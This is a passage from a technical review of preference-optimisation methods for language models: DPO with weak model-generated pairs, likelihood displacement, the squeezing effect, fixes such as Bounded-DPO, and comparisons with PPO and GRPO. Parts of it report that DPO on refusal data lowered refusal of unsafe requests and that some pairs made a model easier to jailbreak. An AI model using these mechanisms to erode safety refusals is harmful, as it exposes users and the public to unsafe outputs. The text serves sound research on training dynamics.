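SFT on three-heading responses lowered the heading count, but DPO raised it far above anything in the data. In the controls, shown in the last two rows, the count fell to 1.1 with reversed pairs and barely changed with pairs that had equal heading counts. So DPO raised the count because the winners had more headings than the losers, not because it encourages headings whatever the labels.

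The figure of 81.1 is also a sign of runaway training. In one sample answer, the model put nearly every word in bold, which technically made each one a heading. The pairs favoured more headings, with no upper limit. If they had favoured a real quality such as detail instead, the same training could have produced an unreadable answer.

### The model's own answers as winners

In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the winners itself, so none could be better than its own work. It answered 50,000 prompts, always choosing the most likely next token, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the losers. The 8B model's average was 63.9 before training, 64.3 after DPO, 62.7 after SFT on its own answers, and 63.2 after DPO on reversed pairs. DPO's gain of 0.4 points is small, but reversing the pairs again had the opposite effect.

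The improvement must have come from the losers. If the winners were ordinary samples from the policy, their gradients would average to zero, and DPO's expected first step would only move the policy away from the weaker model. This holds only approximately when the winners are generated by always choosing the most likely token. Pan and colleagues tested the reverse case, sampling the losers from the policy, and DPO behaved much like imitation. Which response matters more therefore depends partly on which one the policy could have generated itself.

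### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

The largest experiment replaced the preference data for Tülu 3. The original recipe collects answers from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and has GPT-4o score them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model, but paired answers from Qwen 2.5 3B with answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and always labeled the 3B answer the winner, without comparing the two. GPT-4o's later judgments matched these labels for 80.5% of the pairs.

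The table gives averages over eleven benchmarks.

| Pairs used for DPO | Score of the model that wrote the winners | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Several, mostly much stronger models | 63.0 |

The small models' pairs matched the original data, but the 0.4-point lead means little, since Geng and colleagues chose the best of five random seeds, as the Tülu 3 team had done. Results also varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. Qwen 3B scored 63.1 on competition mathematics, twice the starting model's 31.2, so its winners were not weak there. Instruction following is better evidence, because both small models scored below the starting model on IFEval. Qwen 3B scored 64.0 and Qwen 1.5B scored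 44.2, yet training on their answers raised the starting model from 71.3 to 78.6.

Training on the same pairs made the model easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests). Its average resistance on three tests fell from 90.1 to 74.7, compared with 79.1 after training on the original Tülu 3 pairs. Qwen 3B was better on average than Qwen 1.5B but less resistant to jailbreaks, at 57.6 against 71.1, so ranking the larger model's responses higher may have taught the model to be less resistant too.

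### Where such pairs lead

A theorem by Pan and colleagues helps explain these results, although they used it to argue for good winners. Suppose that winners come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and losers from $\pi_l$, independently of each other. The DPO loss is then lowest at

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

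This fits the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B, since each model answered separately. Only the ratio of how often the two sources produce a response matters, so a response that is rare in both can still gain probability if the better source produces it more often than the other.

In the four-response example, the policy's average reward is 0.75. Suppose the winners come from a weak model that writes A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.60, 0.28, 0.10 and 0.02, for an average reward of 0.54. The losers come from a weaker model that writes them with probabilities 0.75, 0.20, 0.04 and 0.01, for an average of 0.31. The ratios of the first model's probabilities to the second's are 0.8, 1.4, 2.5 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, DPO's optimum has an average reward of 1.14, higher than that of the original policy or either source model. Training the policy to imitate the winners perfectly would lower its average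 to 0.54.

The formula also reproduces the pattern in the headings experiment. Suppose responses differ only in their number of headings, and the counts follow Poisson distributions with averages of 5.9 for the reference model, 3 for winners and 2 for losers. Each extra heading multiplies the ratio by 1.5, so the optimum has an average of $5.9 \times 1.5^{1/\beta}$ headings, which is 8.9 for $\beta = 1$ and 340 for $\beta = 0.1$. Reversing the pairs lowers the average, and it stays at 5.9 if winners and losers have the same distribution.

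Pan and colleagues emphasise the special case in which $\beta = 1$ and the losers come from the reference model. The formula then reduces to $\pi_w$, so DPO only copies the winners. They call it unreasonable to expect answers much better than the winners, but the general formula doesn't impose that limit. In practice, however, a dataset contains few responses that both sources rarely produce, so training has to extrapolate the ratio for the answers that would improve the model most.

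### Two poor teachers in logistic regression

Geng and colleagues also proved, in a simpler setting, that weak pairs can help. Each model is a vector $\theta$ that labels a point $x$ by the sign of $\theta \cdot x$, and the correct labels come from a vector $\theta^*$. If the points follow a standard normal distribution, a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. Suppose a student's angle is 36°, which gives 80% accuracy, and two teachers' angles are 54° and 72°, which give 70% and 60%.

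Training raises the log-probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's. The two updates cancel whenever the teachers agree. Averaged over all points, the student moves along

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher and $\theta_r$ the worse one. Write $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ for the cosines of the angles that the two teachers and the student make with $\theta^*$. The part of the step that points along $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, here $0.588 - 0.309 = 0.279$. It is positive even though both teachers are worse than the student.

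The rest of the step consists of the teachers' errors. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of the three unit vectors perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The student improves at first if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\; e_0 \cdot (e_c - e_r)$$

The right side is large only if the step reinforces the student's existing errors. The right side is usually close to zero because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With these accuracies and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs improve the student.

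The improvement can be very small. If all the errors are exactly perpendicular, stopping at the best point raises the student's accuracy from 80% to only 80.2%. Continuing to train indefinitely lowers it to 57%, because the teachers' errors outweigh what the student knew.

The model also doesn't explain why imitation hurt Llama. Under the same assumptions, briefly imitating the better teacher would raise the student's accuracy to 81.8%, because independent errors partly cancel, and only prolonged imitation would lower it to 70%. Language models trained on similar text probably share many errors, which the assumption of random teachers leaves out.

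### Evidence that the winner matters more

Pan and colleagues trained the same Tülu 3 starting model and came to a different conclusion. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. They varied either the winner or the loser and measured the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which was 12.7% before training.

| Winner over loser | Winner's average reward | Loser's average reward | Win rate (%) |
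|---|---|---|---|
| Best over high | -0.93 | -3.22 | 33.6 |
| Best over medium | -0.93 | -4.18 | 34.2 |
| Best over low | -0.93 | -4.90 | 34.5 |
| Best over worst | -0.93 | -8.54 | 36.5 |
| High over worst | -3.22 | -8.54 | 30.9 |
| Medium over worst | -4.18 | -8.54 | 26.7 |
| Low over worst | -4.90 | -8.54 | 25.8 |

Replacing the "high" loser with the worst one, while keeping the best winner, widened the reward gap by 5.3 and added 2.9 points. Replacing the "low" winner with the best one, while keeping the worst loser, widened the gap by only 4.0 but added 10.7 points. In a further test, the gap stayed near 3.5 while the winners' average reward fell from -2.98 to -5.15, and the win rate dropped from 33.0% to 24.3%. When the winners were identical, increasing the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added just 1.4 points.

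Even so, the "low over worst" pairs doubled the starting win rate. The five grades also compare responses with one another, not with the model's own answers. We therefore cannot tell from this experiment how DPO performs when the winners are worse than the model's own answers, the case that interested Geng and colleagues.

### A threshold for the winner

Geng and colleagues examined quality and gap together by building 21 datasets, one for each pair among seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's answers on a five-point scale, which gave each dataset an average gap between its two models. Scores after DPO rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

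The winner's quality mattered mainly when it was low. Winners from the 1.5B model, which was far weaker than the model being trained, helped less than their gap over the losers would predict. Once the winners came from a model about as good as the one being trained, better winners added little. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a stronger model, and the gain kept growing with that model's strength. DPO with winners from the 3B model still beat SFT on answers from the 72B model. However, the starting model had already been through SFT on strong answers, which may have left it less to gain from more SFT.

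Both studies found that making losers worse brings little benefit once the gap is wide enough, but they differ on winners. Pan and colleagues gained 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 by moving from "high" to "best" winners, more than would be expected if winner quality mattered little above a threshold. But the same change added an average of only 0.8 points on their other four benchmarks. Geng and colleagues averaged AlpacaEval 2 with ten other tests, so a similar effect would have been hard to see in their results. The conflict is therefore smaller than it appears from the papers' conclusions. Better winners seem to keep improving conversational answers after their effect on knowledge and reasoning has mostly levelled off.

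Strong winners don't guarantee a gain either. Only two of the Qwen datasets made the model worse, and both paired winners from the 72B model with losers from the 32B or 14B model. DPO made both the winners and the losers less probable, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this hurt the model because even the losers were much better than its own answers.

### Imitating a stronger teacher

A developer with access to a stronger model could also skip the pairs and imitate that model's answers. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of using GPT-4. In the first, a base model learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and then trained with DPO on pairs for the other 90%, with GPT-4 choosing the winners. In the second, the base model imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. The paper describes the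 first pipeline as reinforcement learning, but its final stage is offline DPO.

GPT-4's feedback often added more than ten points to the win rate of a model trained on GPT-3.5's answers. But supervised training on GPT-4's answers alone worked as well or better for every base model tested, including versions of Llama and Mistral. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the SFT stage, its feedback added little or nothing. Results were similar when Claude provided both the answers and the feedback. GPT-4 was the judge when its own answers and feedback were compared, which should have favoured the pipeline trained on its preferences.

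This SFT uses new answers from a better source instead of the winners of the same pairs, so it is not winner-only fine-tuning. Sharma and colleagues illustrated its advantage in an example with 100 possible actions. The teacher's choices centred on the 80th percentile of reward and the student's on the 40th. Imitating 500,000 of the teacher's choices gave a higher reward than fitting a reward function to 500,000 pairs from the student and computing the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.1$, because the student's pairs contained too few good actions to reinforce.

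They caution against extending the result to human feedback, because people find comparing answers easier than writing them, while a language model usually needs about as much compute to write an answer as to judge two.

Imitation also stops helping once the student catches up with its teacher. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a reasoning model that had already been through SFT. More SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B made it worse, but the same answers were useful for DPO once the developers paired them with much poorer ones. Sharma and colleagues' base models, by contrast, were far behind GPT-4, which helps explain why imitation worked so well for them.

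### Differences other than quality

Later work has reproduced the main effect and found limits to it. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems. SFT on answers from s1-7B, a weaker model, lowered its scores. DPO with s1-7B's answers as the winners and s1-3B's as the losers helped about as much as DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model.

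They then had one model write all the responses and varied which answers were correct. The score rose from about 71.1 before training to between 71.9 and 73.0 with every combination, even when the winner was wrong and the loser right. This is hard to reconcile with the reversed pairs that hurt Llama. Swapping winner and loser reverses DPO's first step, so the two orders should have roughly opposite effects. Some of these gains may therefore be due to chance or something in the training that doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

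A gap in average quality can also come with other differences that are easier to learn. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, prove a simple result for a dataset in which one model writes every winner and another writes every loser. If a feature such as bullet points appears in a fraction $p_c$ of winners and $p_r$ of losers, then that feature alone identifies the winner with accuracy

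$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If 70% of winners and 30% of losers contain bullet points, a classifier that looks only at bullet points can tell winners from losers with 70% accuracy, and collecting more pairs doesn't reduce that accuracy. For one pair of models, a classifier that used only formatting could separate winners from losers perfectly in mathematics.

Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on such pairs from several sets of generators. These pairs lowered its scores by 0.14 points on average, while pairs from many models, judged by an AI, raised them by 4.80. Geng and colleagues had matched the results of the original preference data with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The generators may explain part of the disagreement. In Curci and colleagues' Qwen pairs, the winner was the longer answer about 82% of the time, whereas in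 Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the winners were shorter on average than the losers. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), pairs from 7B and 3B versions of a search model also made Qwen3-8B slightly worse at answering questions that require several steps.

With more generators, any one model's habits predict the label less reliably. Curci and colleagues drew pairs from nine models, which they ranked by benchmark score instead of using a judge. Three of the four models they trained on these pairs improved more than they did with a single pair of generators. Gemma 2 2B's average gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points, still well below its gain from the judged data.

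## When contrastive training lowers the winner's probability

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the winner's and loser's log-probabilities, so training can reduce the loss while making both responses less likely.

| | Winner's log-probability | Loser's log-probability | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | -100 | -100 | 0.69 |
| After training | -110 | -130 | 0.13 |

The winner's implicit reward is now -1 and the loser's is -3. Used as a classifier, the policy gives the winner an 88% chance of beating the loser, but it is about 22,000 times less likely to write the winner than before.

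When the winner and loser both become less probable, other responses must become more probable, as happened when Tajwar and colleagues trained Pythia on AlpacaFarm. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the drop in the winner's probability "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They consider it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the winner, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

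### Preferring No to Never

To find the cause, Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asks whether the model would make a given statement, such as that the end justifies the means. After a short round of SFT, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single pair, and they repeated this with ten prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the winner's probability between any two steps, averaged over the runs in which the loss fell steadily.

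| Model | Winner over loser | Winner's probability |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 |

When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the lost probability went mostly to other spellings of "Yes", which is harmless. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average within five steps, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to lowercase "no". In Gemma-2B, "No" ended up more likely than it was at the start.

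The winner's probability can fall because of how the model's last layer computes logits. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden representation, and each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called its unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of the two. To favour No over Never, training moves the hidden representation along the difference between their unembeddings, which raises the logit of every token whose unembedding points in a similar direction. If the unembeddings of No and Never are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the difference may be nearly perpendicular to No's unembedding. In Gemma-2B, the difference had a component of length 3.14 perpendicular to No's unembedding and one of length 0.16 along it.

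For example, suppose the unembeddings are (1, 0) for No, (1, -1) for Never and (0, 2) for Yes. The difference between No and Never is (0, 1). A step of 0.5 in that direction leaves No's logit unchanged, lowers Never's by 0.5 and raises Yes's by 1. Starting probabilities of 60% for No, 10% for Never and 30% for Yes become 41%, 4% and 55%. No is now about ten times as likely as Never, up from six, so the DPO loss has fallen, but the model's most likely answer is now Yes. This example keeps the unembeddings fixed. Training them too would directly raise No's logit and lower Never's, which could outweigh this effect.

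### Finding the pairs responsible

For responses of any length, a small DPO step changes the winner's log-probability by

$$\eta\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big(\lVert g(y_w)\rVert^2 - g(y_w)\cdot g(y_l)\big)$$

The winner's probability falls if the second term in the last bracket is larger than the first. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the loser's gradient to be longer than the winner's. It cannot happen in the example with four free logits, because DPO's step there raises the winner's logit and lowers only the loser's.

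Razin and colleagues derived a similar expression that doesn't require computing gradients. Let $s_w$ be the sum of the hidden representations from which the model predicts the winner's tokens, and $s_l$ the same sum for the loser. Their score, called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity), is

$$s_w \cdot s_l - \lVert s_w \rVert^2$$

A higher score means the winning and losing responses are more similar, and it predicts a larger fall in the winner's probability. The derivation treats each hidden representation as a free parameter and sets a group of coefficients, which are mostly positive in practice, to 1.

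To test the score, they took 512 UltraFeedback pairs at each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. The higher the group's score, the more the probability of its winners fell, except in the lowest group, where it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these drops.

The score partly reflects response length. Hidden representations of different responses nearly always have a positive inner product, so a longer loser adds more positive terms to the score. In the highest-scoring pairs, the loser was often the longer response.

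### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The most worrying result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, each write two answers to each of about 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal. A judge model marked which answers were refusals, and a refusal always beat a compliant answer. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model picked the winner.

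One pass of DPO made both models refuse less often, even on the training prompts.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. The labels on those pairs didn't indicate whether to refuse, and choosing the winner at random gave similar results. DPO still raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's, which moved probability from refusals in general to answers that complied. Training only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of compliant answers reduced the refusal rate. The researchers used the largest learning rate at which the loss still fell, so a lower one might have done less damage.

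This task was narrow, and a small change in meaning decides whether an answer is safe. DPO usually improves general instruction following, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign there. It seems to have been benign in Tajwar and colleagues' AlpacaFarm runs.

### How pushing down a rare response raises the favourite

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace the freed probability through the softmax function instead. Consider a step that only lowers the log-probability of a response $y$. With free logits it moves them along $-g(y)$, so

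$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,\big(1-\pi(y)\big), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\,\pi(j) \quad \text{for } j \neq y$$

Every other logit rises in proportion to that response's current probability, so the most common one rises most. The probabilities must still sum to one. For a small step, this gives

$$\Delta \log \pi(i) = \eta\,\Big(\pi(i) + \pi(y) - \sum_j \pi(j)^2\Big) \quad \text{for } i \neq y$$

The sum of the squared probabilities is large when a few responses have most of the probability. When training pushes down $y$, another response gains probability only if its own probability plus that of $y$ exceeds this sum. The most likely response other than $y$ always meets this condition, but the rest may not.

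For the four-response policy, the sum is 0.365. If training pushes down D, which has a probability of 0.05, another response gains probability only if it starts above 0.315, and only A does. If training pushes down A, every other response gains. The table gives the exact probabilities after a step with $\eta = 1$.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
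| After pushing down D | 0.579 | 0.285 | 0.122 | 0.014 |
| After pushing down A | 0.324 | 0.433 | 0.186 | 0.056 |

Pushing D down raises A's probability by more than twice as much as D loses, because B and C lose probability too. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the response being pushed down is rarer. Language models have very peaked distributions over the next token, and a loser written by another model may contain many tokens to which the policy gives low probability.

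DPO also pushes up the winner, and for one-token answers to the same prompt this cancels the squeeze exactly, as shown earlier for the first DPO step. Longer answers differ from some token onward, and after that the model predicts their tokens from different preceding text. Once the answers differ, pushing down the loser's tenth token, for example, squeezes the distribution that follows the loser's first nine tokens, and the winner's update no longer cancels that squeeze. Ren and Sutherland leave the full interaction between the two updates to later work.

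They looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. They tracked the probabilities of winners, losers, paraphrases of both and unrelated sentences, all of which eventually fell during DPO. They also added up the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the winner's text. This total rose from -113 to -63 over eight passes through the data. SFT had raised the winners' own log-probability by less, from -130 to -90.

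The most likely tokens may not form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the squeeze may explain why models repeat phrases after long DPO training. More SFT before DPO made the probabilities of the other responses fall faster, which fits the theory because SFT on winners makes the distribution more peaked and the losers less likely.

### Scoring the two parts over a whole run

The derivation covers a single step, whereas training takes many, and the winner's update changes the model along the way. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026), therefore measured each part of the update throughout training. Their method, endpoint probing, takes held-out prompts $x'$ and the answers $y_{\text{end}}$ that the final model writes to them. It then looks back at earlier checkpoints and asks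 whether each part of the update was moving the model toward those answers. The score for a loss $\mathcal{L}$ is

$$\delta(\mathcal{L}) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{end}} \mid x')\big]$$

A small step on $\mathcal{L}$ reduces $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ by about $\eta\,\delta$, so a positive score $\delta$ means the step makes the final answers more likely. Because gradients add, the score of the whole update is the sum of the scores of its two parts, one that raises the probability of winners and one that lowers the probability of losers. A positive score doesn't mean the model is improving, because its final answers could be poor.

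The researchers first checked a method that uses only negative gradients to make a model forget text. Its score stayed positive throughout, so pushing responses down can steer a model steadily towards particular alternatives. The loser's part of DPO behaved differently. They trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback and probed it with two kinds of prompts:

- With held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the winner's part moved the model towards its final answers, and the loser's part had no clear effect.
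- With prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, the winner's part moved the model towards its final answers early in training while the loser's part moved it away. Later the two exchanged roles. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar change.

The loser's part thus helped to form the final answers only late in training and only on prompts from outside the training set. Removing it early still lowered the model's win rate, as did removing the winner's part late. Wang and colleagues conclude that whichever part is not leading restrains the other. They also argue that extending the squeezing effect from one step to a whole DPO run can be misleading.

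With PPO, the updates were nearly perpendicular to the direction of the final answers. Responses with positive advantages moved the model towards those answers, and responses with negative advantages moved it slightly farther away. GRPO produced a similar pattern when used to train Gemma4-E4B to call software functions. Wang and colleagues read this as a sign that negative updates sustain exploration by keeping the model from settling too early on its current answers. They acknowledge that the scores alone don't show whether training finds better answers this way.

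If every sample is fresh and scored only as right or wrong, the two parts should move the policy in the same average direction for each prompt, as they do with fresh preference pairs. Their opposition must therefore depend on other features of these runs, such as graded rewards or reused samples. Exploration is only one possible explanation.

Wang and colleagues also varied the strength of the two parts during training. Their version of DPO gradually shifts weight from the winner to the loser, and their versions of PPO and GRPO strengthen or weaken the negative part. These versions had higher average scores than the standard methods on every model and task tested.

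### Repairs and their effects

The simplest fix is to add the SFT loss on the winner, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$, to the DPO loss. This raises the winner's probability directly, but the SFT term can easily dominate training. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that with the common settings $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the SFT term contributes at least ten times as much to the winner's gradient as DPO does, and twenty times as much on the first step. The method then behaves much like fine-tuning on the winners alone, which is a poor choice when the winners are worse than the model's own answers.

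DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the winner is less likely than it was under the reference model. Cho and colleagues argue that training can still minimize the loss by driving the loser's probability to zero, whatever the winner's probability is, as long as it doesn't fall below its reference value.

Their own repair, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the loss can gain from the loser. It replaces the loser's probability in the DPO loss with a mixture:

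$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

This $\lambda$ is unrelated to PPO's. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loser's probability under the mixture can never fall below half its original value. The downward push on the loser's log-probability is multiplied by $\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)/\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x)$, which starts at 0.5 and drops to about 0.01 once the loser is a hundred times less likely than it was at the start. Any further reduction in the loss then has to come mainly from raising the winner's probability.

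The mixture also guarantees a minimum probability for the winner. If training on a single pair has not increased the loss, then

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x)} \ge \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \ge (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

because the mixture is at least $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the winner can lose at most half its probability. The guarantee doesn't extend to each pair in a large dataset, where the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

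Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes. DPO lowered the winners' probability, and all three repairs raised it. The SFT term pushed it towards 100% and moved the model far from the reference model, whereas Bounded-DPO and DPO-Positive kept the model close.

They then compared the methods in normal training, using IFEval and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The table gives scores in per cent.

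| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO scored highest each time, 0.7 to 0.9 points above the next best method. Cho and colleagues ran each method once and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so gaps this small could be due to chance. Keeping the winner's probability up therefore seems to help at most modestly on these general tests.

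The benefit was much larger in the refusal experiment. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, about 18 pairs. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it, but filtering stopped working when they kept much more than 15% of the original data. Adding an SFT term to the loss on the full dataset also prevented the fall, but it raised the refusal rate less. The researchers also tried pairs from other models in which people had labelled one answer a refusal and the other not. These caused no displacement, though they were trained on with a lower learning rate.

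As a less obvious remedy, Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on the losers as well as the winners before DPO, so that DPO would no longer push down the probability of responses that were already unlikely. Using Qwen1.5-1.8B, they compared this method with the usual recipe on 1,000 test questions. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model whose SFT had included the losers.

| Passes of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
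|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Imitating the losers made the model slightly worse at first, but it did better after DPO. The judges disagree about how large the gain is, and after two passes the second judge's preference could be due to chance.

Later fixes modify the loser's gradient directly. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to losers that already have low probability under the model. DPO gives these pairs a small weight, but often not small enough, so the paper proposes reducing only the loser's part of the gradient. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes the problem to negative updates that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply.

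### Why fresh samples correct the drift

All these repairs leave the dataset fixed or shrink it, so a response outside the pairs can gain probability without being judged. When training samples new responses from the policy, that response eventually appears and the reward model scores it. If the score is below the baseline, the policy gradient lowers the response's probability. This correction happens more often as the response becomes more likely. A bad response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight samples, but at 10% it appears in 57% of them.

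Online DPO benefits in the same way, because the response appears as the loser in new pairs. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues sampled pairs from the model being trained, but only once, before training. As the model began to comply with unsafe requests, there were no new pairs in which those answers lost. Fresh sampling would have produced more pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer, which tend to have low similarity scores.

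Losing responses freshly sampled from the policy also cause less squeezing. They consist mostly of tokens the policy assigns high probability, so lowering their probability resembles lowering the probability of A in the four-response example, where the freed probability is shared among the other responses.

In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into a pair of loudspeaker settings in a strict format, which makes drift easy to count. GRPO gave any malformed answer the lowest reward, while DPO trained on pairs collected beforehand. The table shows the percentage of valid answers to a type of request that was not in the training data.

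| $\beta$ | GRPO, 0.5B model | DPO, 0.5B model | GRPO, 1.5B model | DPO, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 81 | 100 | 69 |
| 1.0 | 94 | 98 | 100 | 10 |

Stylianou and colleagues explain that DPO compares the two answers in each pair while the probabilities of all other answers change without supervision. GRPO samples those other answers and penalises the malformed ones. It is less clear that DPO made the models forget the format, because both DPO models produced no valid answers with $\beta = 0$, where the standard DPO loss is constant and gives no gradient. That 0% may therefore be the untrained models' rate with the short prompt used in training, in which case DPO failed to teach the format reliably. GRPO's advantage would still come from testing the answers the model currently writes.

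Fresh sampling helps only if the reward model gives bad responses low rewards, and even then, some negative updates can be harmful. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Ren and Sutherland's analysis to GRPO and defines a score for identifying harmful tokens before each update.

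## PPO and online training against offline DPO

PPO and DPO both use losing responses, so comparing them tests whether sampling and scoring new responses works better than training directly on a fixed set of pairs. Several teams ran such comparisons in 2024, and PPO or another online method usually did better. In later experiments, DPO performed about as well as policy-gradient methods when it too was trained on fresh samples.

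### The 2024 contests

By early 2024, many of the best results on academic benchmarks came from DPO, although OpenAI had used PPO for ChatGPT. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether PPO was worse or just poorly tuned. They used Llama 2 7B for dialogue and safety and Code Llama 34B for competitive programming. They also tested iterated DPO, a form of online DPO that collects new preference pairs in rounds.

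| Task and measure | SFT model | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety: safe answers (%) | 52.1 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Safety: helpfulness relative to a released model | -2.12 | -2.86 | -2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved (%) | 38.6 | Not tested | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| CodeContests, problems solved (%) | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

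DPO also did worse than PPO on the safety data. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, it gave safe answers 55.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for PPO. An extra round of SFT on safe answers raised DPO's rate to 71.8%, and also removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%.

The programming results are weaker evidence about learning from human preferences, because PPO's reward came from running each new program on test cases. On CodeContests, DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, and after one pass through them it wrote meaningless code. This looks like an extreme case of the drift that fresh samples can correct.

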